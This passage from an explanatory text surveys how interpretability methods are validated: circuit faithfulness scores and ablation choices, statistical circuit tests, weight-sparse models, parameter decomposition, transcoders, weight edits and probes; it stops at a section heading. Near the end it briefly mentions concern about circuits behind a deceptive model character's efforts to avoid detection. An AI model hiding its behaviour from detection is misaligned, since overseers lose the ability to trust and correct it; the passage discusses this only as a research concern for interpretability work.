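*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. It then re-scored the published IOI circuit with different procedures. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's *logit difference*, the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. They had mean-ablated whole components, each at every word position where the circuit did not use it.

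When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated the excluded parts at every word position. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how many prompts were used to compute the mean.

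The score also depended on whether the results were averaged across prompts before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also matched the model fairly well on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

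Miller and colleagues also showed that a circuit can be right under one ablation and wrong under another, using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a small transformer. One such model calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that signal unchanged, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the signal. ACDC's developers had counted such edges as part of the correct answer even though their searches used resampling, so three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct answer and to run the search, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

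A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the ablation procedure. A claim such as "this circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI)" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies what the rest of the model could still contribute after ablation.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A single average also gives no threshold for calling a circuit correct. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into three strict statistical tests.

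- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence.* With the circuit ablated, the score of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter more than an irrelevant edge. To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

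The tests covered two planted Tracr circuits and four circuits found in trained models. Among the four, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit names the next variable in the documentation of a Python function. The Greater-Than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

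| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

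The failures are more informative than the passes. All of the tests measure task performance under ablation, much as the original researchers did, yet most of the circuits still failed. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

A popular check on a circuit is to ablate it and see whether the behaviour disappears. When activations were replaced with those from altered prompts, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit reduced performance more than ablating the entire model. A large drop in performance is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains the whole mechanism.

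### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this method selects the better of two circuits when both are available. They were concerned that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, an effect they call *context distortion*. A circuit might score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better.

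They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would usually preserve more of the behaviour. They measured F on 100 prompts and a second quantity, Q, on another 100. Q is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, it is the share of predicted years that are late enough.) A circuit cannot run without some input from the edges outside it, so Q always used resampling, whichever ablation they used for F. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the other, the score *misranks* the pair when

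Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

#### Edited circuits and discovered circuits

In their first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models and ten planted circuits from the benchmark InterpBench. They made variants by replacing part of each circuit, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit, with components outside it. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of variants on the four pretrained-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is about what random guessing would give. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher was worse on Q by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

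They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks.

| Discovery method | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

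Under resampling, the rates for the discovered circuits were 13.2% to 24.4%, higher than for the edited circuits. One likely reason is that the discovered circuits all came from searches for a high score and so differed less in quality, which makes any score less useful for ranking them. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did about as badly as the KL-based score.

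Most misranked pairs of circuits under resampling differed little in Q. The median difference was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two of the 300 answers used to calculate Q (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement signals). Of the 959 misranked pairs, 36 differed by at least five points. Choosing by F among the outputs of one method was therefore unlikely to lead to a much worse circuit, at least as measured by Q. Large differences were more common under zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least five points.

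#### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or published circuits. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points on Q, and the misranking persisted on new prompts. On some of the edges outside the circuits, they changed the replacement signal back to the one the intact model produces on the same prompt. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges for which this made F rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of their groups of edges (typically the edges into a single component) was enough.

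This shows that the replacement signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence of how often they cause errors, because the 100 cases were not a random sample and the search could try up to 50 sets of edges for each. When two circuits have nearly equal scores, many changes to the surrounding signals could reverse their order, including changes unrelated to the original error. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also supply information that neither circuit computes, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

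#### How independent the second measure is

Q uses new prompts and a different statistic, but it is still measured by running the circuit with everything else ablated. When F also uses resampling, a circuit that happens to cope well with resampled signals scores better on both, so comparing them can't reveal that advantage. The rates under resampling may therefore understate the problem.

They may also overstate it because F and Q can disagree when neither is distorted. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 95% and 5%, and another gives 48% and 52%. The first agrees with the model's answer but has a KL divergence of 0.69. The second gives the other answer, but its divergence is only 0.01. Q ranks the first circuit higher, while F ranks the second higher, which is arguably the better ranking. Geng and colleagues accept that small changes near a tie can flip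 an answer, and this probably explains some of their small misrankings.

The jump to 53.4% comes from comparing F under zero ablation with Q under resampling, and Miller and colleagues had shown that these two ablations can require different circuits. The result is strong evidence that the choice of ablation can decide which circuit looks better. But it doesn't show that resampling gives the right answer, because Q measured under zero ablation might have favoured the other circuit.

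Geng and colleagues claim only that faithfulness can be a misleading measure of behaviour, because a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. A more independent test would have to compare circuits on something other than their output under ablation, such as whether they match a planted mechanism or correctly predict something about the intact model.

### An agent trained on faithfulness

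Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, made faithfulness the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest for a behaviour. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. The reward is the change in

w × (1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, and τ is a target for the faithfulness score f. Khadka defines f as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed, so f is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. The weight λ is large, so the agent mostly learns to remove as many edges as it can without letting f fall below the target.

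Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion), then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours. The agent's circuits had f between 0.83 and nearly 1. Because an agent can learn to exploit its reward, Khadka added three checks.

- *Recovery.* The circuit should contain the components that earlier studies had named. Six of the new behaviours had such a list, and the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components.
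- *Necessity.* With the circuit ablated, f should collapse. It fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- *Specificity.* A random circuit of the same size should do badly. These had an f of 0.00.

The specificity test is the least independent of the reward because it uses the same score under the same kind of ablation. A circuit chosen by an agent trained to keep f high should easily outscore random edges. The necessity test reverses the intervention, which the reward never does, but it still measures f, and Shi and colleagues found that removal tests can mislead.

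Only the recovery check compares the circuits with something outside the reward, namely the components other researchers had named. But those researchers had often relied on ablation too, and the check does not penalise a circuit for including too much. The six circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, while GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers. With at least three edges for every head and layer in the model, a circuit could include most of the named components just because it is large. A fairer baseline than zero would be the number of named components that a random or attribution-ranked circuit of the same size recovers.

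Khadka's comparison with other methods also shows that circuits of very different sizes can meet the same faithfulness target. On IOI, all three methods found circuits with an f of at least 0.9, but ACDC's had 211 edges, the one from a search based on EAP-IG scores had 1,000, and the agent's had 1,123.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Ordinary models may have no small, readable circuits. So in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 non-zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others.

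"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a mask was trained to select individual neurons and channels rather than whole attention heads, and everything outside the mask was mean-ablated, or fixed at its average activation. Training minimised task error plus a penalty for circuit size. This objective rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the full model, so it measures faithfulness less directly than KL divergence does. At the same task error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall ability. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged task performance.

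Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from predictions about the unpruned model. One task was to decide whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. In the circuit, one channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that signal over the preceding text, and another head applies a threshold. If the model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. The pruning objective did not reward these predictions. However, Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and they say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

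#### Circuits that the full model does not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on short stories and largely reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but pruning still produced a small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

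Some nodes also changed roles. In one circuit, a node was active on female names, but in the full model it was active on male names. In another circuit, an attention head that attended back to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over every word. The circuit still worked because the only signals left for the head to copy came from names.

The clearest test used a new kind of sentence. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to choose between "him" and "her" to match the first person named. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender also gives the right answer. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits that had met the error target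 gave the right answer almost no probability. These circuits had learned a rule that the full model could not have been relying on, and testing them on new sentences with one male and one female name would not have revealed this.

*Layer normalisation*, which rescales activations to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the final layer normalisation magnifies whatever is left and can make a few weak contributions to the right answer look decisive. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. These circuits generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so the change did not solve the problem.

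Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but later suspected that this choice had made the circuits less faithful. The results are therefore evidence against selecting circuits by size and task error, not against weight-sparse training itself. They also don't contradict the bracket predictions, which were about the full model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time instead of using task-specific circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. Testing individual weights matters because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits one task may fail on another.

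A commenter on Drori's post identified a more general weakness in fixed ablations. In a very large graph, a search can choose parts to remove whose effects cancel out, so that the few remaining nodes seem to produce the output on their own. The commenter proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded parts, so that a circuit cannot depend on one particular combination of removals.

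## Parameter decomposition: training against ablations

Circuit searches use components chosen by the network's designers, such as attention heads, and usually ablate everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into new, simpler parts and trains them so that the output changes little under many different patterns of ablation.

The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. For example, the part of the weights that stores the capital of France should make no difference when a model is closing a bracket. If so, it should be possible to write the weights as a sum of parts, most of which could be removed on any given input without changing the output.

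Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, doesn't achieve this. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), it cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, and it handles one layer at a time, but a mechanism may span several. That paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which learns parts that each cover the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that APD trains the parts to add up to the original weights and, on each input, activates only those with the highest attribution scores.

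APD took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, which uses smaller parts, learns to predict which ones matter, and checks the predictions with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model.

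### Parts, importances and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term UVᵀ is one part, a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of an activation x with the read direction V and adds that multiple of the write direction U to the output. If V · x is 3, the part adds 3U. The remainder Δ is whatever the parts leave out, so the parts and Δ always sum exactly to the original matrix. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

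A second network, the importance function, gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. During training, a mask m multiplies each part, where

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, a part with an importance of 0.4 keeps at least 40% of it, and a part with an importance of 0 can keep any amount from none to all. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. Ideally, the network's output would stay the same for every possible choice of r. Nobody can try them all, so the training loss, which has five terms, samples some of them.

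- *Random reconstruction* is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with r drawn at random.
- *Adversarial reconstruction* is the same divergence, but with r chosen by gradient ascent to make it as large as possible.
- *Importance* is a penalty on the importances, so that few parts count as necessary on each input.
- *Frequency* is an extra penalty on parts that are important often. One part that does two unrelated jobs adds no more importance than two specialised parts would, since only one job comes up at a time. The frequency penalty makes the specialised parts cheaper.
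- *Remainder* is a penalty on the size of Δ.

### Why one joint ablation is not enough

Suppose that on some input, part A raises the score for the word "her" by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an importance of 0 for both would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together. But if both have an importance of 0, VPD's masks can also keep A and remove B, which changes the score by 5. VPD therefore has to treat both parts as important, which is correct because the network uses both.

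Random masks only partly expose this problem. With 100 such pairs, random masks would typically shift the score by about 20, while keeping every A and removing every B would shift it by 500. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they found masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

The stricter requirement also blocks a trick like that of L2X's selector, which encoded a digit in its choice of pixel. VPD's importance function reads activations from every layer and every position, including later ones. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain. A network that large could learn to recognise individual inputs and switch on parts made specially for them.

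Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every training input has its own part. Such a decomposition could reproduce every training output even with all the other parts removed, but it would be a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network. It fails once the masks can switch on parts that belong to other inputs, because those parts interfere with the output.

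### Results on a small language model

The decomposed network has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 main weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 stayed live, with an average importance above one millionth. On average, 205 parts, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above 0 at each position.

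The next table shows how well the network predicts new text with only some of the parts and without Δ. The last column shows how far into its original training the network was when it had the same loss.

| Parts present | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
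| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the 205 or so important parts raises the network's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The network had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so this increase cancels the improvement from the remaining 88%.

The last three rows are somewhat independent of the training objective because VPD never trains on their masks. Bushnaq and colleagues say the scores are useful only for this reason. If they had put the same masks into the loss, almost perfect reconstruction would have been trivial and would not have shown that the parts captured more of the computation.

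### A stronger adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the divergence under adversarial masks the most important measure. They calculate it by starting a new adversary on each batch of text and giving it more steps than the training adversary, which makes only three updates per training step and carries its masks over to the next batch. This guards against a decomposition that has only learned to trap one particular adversary.

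| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Spreading the probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps and beyond, the masked network's predictions are therefore much worse than this uniform distribution.

VPD trains against an adversary, so the 0.83 at 20 steps is close to a score on its own objective. Like a score on held-out data, it shows only that the training generalizes, here to a new and somewhat stronger attack. The failure at 320 steps is more informative because it shows that removing some combination of parts destroys the output, even though the importance function had marked them as removable.

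Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. In a network with superposition, idle circuits still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each shift a score by 0.01, up or down at random. Their total effect is normally about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the circuits pushing downwards can raise the score by about 5. To resist that attack, a decomposition would have to count all 1,000 circuits as important, and it would no longer be a short description of what the network is doing.

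For this reason, the evaluation adversary must use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it cannot tailor them to the noise in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a decomposition should survive the ablations people would realistically make when studying or editing the network. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and they are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

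The noise argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't show that the failure at 320 steps is harmless. The masks behind that failure damaged the output across a batch of 128 texts, which suggests a systematic fault. But the adversary could adjust tens of thousands of values, so it may have fitted them to that batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would help tell the two explanations apart.

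#### Six parts or 150

The choice of masks also changes which circuit a search finds. After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that still predicted "her". When they used only the importances as masks, six parts were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four steps of adversarial ablation then reduced it to below 0.0005. When they included the adversary in the search, 150 parts remained, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The forum post that announced the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, concludes that this casts some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods.

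An experiment on the full network supports the adversarial version. On the prompt "< u , v", the network predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's attention output parts in layer 1 from the full network lowered this to 0.015. The circuit gave nearly the same result, 0.021, under adversarial masks, but with the importances as masks the probability stayed at about 1, as if those parts did not matter. But even the large circuits are not faithful copies of the network. Under random masks, the 150 parts give "her" a probability of 0.999, far above the network's own 0.586, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one that matched the network's.

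### The comparison with transcoders

A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. A per-layer transcoder approximates one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the network's loss rose. At the same sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder, under all three ways of counting active elements.

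That test favours VPD because it measures the network's final output, which VPD trains on, whereas transcoders normally train to match the activations at each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too, using three set-ups. In the first, each transcoder received the original network's activations. In the second, it received activations already altered by the earlier transcoders. In the third, it replaced a single layer while the others stayed intact. They then tested every method in all three set-ups. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

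| Method | Same set-up as in training | Different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with altered activations |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original activations |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested in the set-up they were trained for, but VPD's performance is much more stable when the set-up changes. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders overfit their training objective and VPD does not. For example, a transcoder trained on altered activations learns to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders, which is unrelated to what the original layer computes.

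The change of set-up is a held-out criterion for the transcoders, but less so for VPD. VPD masks a random selection of weight matrices at each training step, so, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, its training already includes conditions resembling all three set-ups. Its stability is still useful, but part of it comes from this broader training.

### Agreement, splitting and labels

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind VPD, lists four properties of VPD's parts in its plain-language *Paper Summary*: they add up to the original network, are simple, are rarely important, and still behave like the original. According to the summary, if the parts have these properties, we can be confident of having found "real, computational structure". But VPD's training rewards or enforces all four, so this validation is circular unless other evidence supports it.

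Agreement between random seeds is modest. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with the most similar part from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on the final output did slightly worse, but per-layer transcoders trained normally reached 0.81. They are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a part's appearance in a single run is not enough to support a claim about it. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report strong agreement for a version of VPD that decomposes only what the network uses on a few chosen inputs.

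VPD does better on *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half the usual number to four times as many, and VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of parts between the smallest and largest VPD runs. This result is partly independent of the training objective, because the loss has no term for dictionary size, but VPD's masks do penalise splitting directly. A decomposition can also have a stable number of parts without having the right ones.

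The parts also tend to be active on recognisable kinds of text. On the odd-one-out test, they scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders, though only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this cut-off by noting that it barely affects the reconstruction, raising the loss from 2.94 to 2.95. Since latents from random networks can also have good descriptions, readable parts are weak evidence that VPD has found the network's mechanisms.

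An outside comparison was much less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD's parts scored 0.20 on the odd-one-out test, which is exactly chance, while the parts from their own method scored 0.62. They suspect that the final output gives too weak a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model, and adding a reward for reproducing the matrix's own output did improve VPD. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the results on a four-layer network will carry over to larger ones.

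### Networks with known mechanisms

The mechanisms in toy models are known, so researchers can check a method's results against them directly. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found that SPD recovered these mechanisms better than APD had. Vigouroux and Sharkey used a toy model with 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature, and applied their targeted version to three of the features. It found exactly the three corresponding mechanisms, and these stayed inactive on other inputs.

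Neither the losses nor the importance function uses the known answer, so these are stronger tests than any reconstruction score. They are not completely independent, because Bushnaq and colleagues also used toy models to develop the adversarial loss and choose its settings. A method that failed on the toy models would probably never have been applied to a language model.

### Editing the weights by hand

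If a part does what its description implies, researchers should be able to change its write direction and predict how the network will behave. The training objective rewards parts that can be removed safely when they are unimportant, but it doesn't reward them for responding usefully to this kind of edit.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the network complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They could not simply tie "o" to the colon, because colons mostly appear in ordinary text. In the second MLP layer from the end, they found six parts that were active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They picked one and replaced its write direction U with

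−α × (the direction that raises the score for "o"),

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this part's reading V · x is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel. The edit needed no training, and it raised the probability of "o" as predicted.

They measured side effects by how far the edited network's output diverged from the original's, both on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on text where the part was unimportant. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network with LoRA adapters to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons, but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, their side effects were smaller in both places.

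Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that they cherry-picked the task because the network seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. They also measured success only on tokens where the chosen part was active, so emoticons where it was inactive could not lower the score. The result supports the claim that this part affects emoticon predictions, but not Goodfire's broader statement that the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces.

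#### Swapping two abbreviations

Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding prediction about a 12-layer language model that had memorised two standard Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The targeted method found 248 parts involved in completing these lines. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. They predicted that the model would then complete the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np".

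The swap worked, including in realistic code, and the model's predictions on most other text hardly changed. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this a stricter test than ablation because the decomposition does not optimise for it. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't pick a success from many attempts.

As a control, they also decomposed the model by training on only the two prompts. The resulting parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them had heavy side effects elsewhere, which shows why good reconstruction is not enough. The targeted method does better partly because its training discourages interference with other text, but that training did not include the swap. Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that short memorised phrases are easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably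 be harder.

#### A part for German that also handled Italian

The forum post *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, by a member of the VPD team, describes a later attempt to remove German from the VPD paper's 67-million-parameter network by changing the strength of existing parts. Rescaling 16 parts often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general, so the next attempt changed only the one part whose label mentioned only German.

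Training that single number reversed the part's sign and reduced the network's performance on German to chance, with very little damage to English. The training needed about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for the LoRA adapters, although the decomposition had already used plenty of German. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, even though the training was set up to preserve only English. An adapter limited to the same weight matrix still damaged both languages, so the benefit did not come only from choosing the right matrix.

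However, the edit made the model worse at Italian, which the label gave no reason to expect. A closer look at the texts that activated the part suggested that it did not handle only German. The edit therefore exposed a mistake in the label, which a language model had written from examples. It also supported the narrower claim that the part handles German separately from French and Spanish.

Emoticons, two Python imports and German all appear in a small share of the training text, which suits a method that penalises parts that are often important. A reader of the announcement worried that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind a deceptive character's efforts to avoid detection, might be active on many tokens. The VPD team pointed out in reply that the method had found two parts, used on nearly every token, that together direct attention to the previous word. But they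 acknowledged that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if they were all active everywhere.

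## Fitted matches between a network and a proposed algorithm

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, and researchers work out afterwards what each part does. With other methods, researchers start with a hypothesis, for example that a network tracks parts of speech or adds numbers in two steps, and train a map to find the hypothesised quantity in the activations. But the map may learn to compute the quantity itself instead of finding it there.

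### Probes and control tasks

The simplest fitted map is a probe, a classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything about the text, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network did.

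To measure this, they trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

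| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags does not show that the larger neural network can memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore come from words being easier to identify there. Hewitt and Liang chose the 10-unit probe for its selectivity, so its selectivity score of 16.6 is no longer an independent check on that probe.

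*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A low control score shows that a probe is bad at this memorisation, but doesn't show that it reads grammar from the activations.

Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Activations from early positions recover it more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed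 it.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers run an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Researchers choose the part of the activation that supposedly holds S. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 1). Then they copy that part of the activation from the source run into the base run and let the base run finish.

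In the algorithm, this changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 12. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

- 6, the original answer, if the copied part had no effect
- 10, the source's answer, if it carried the whole sum
- 7, if it carried b + c, as in an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. RAVEL's edits to facts about cities are swaps of this kind.

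### A rotation trained to pass the test

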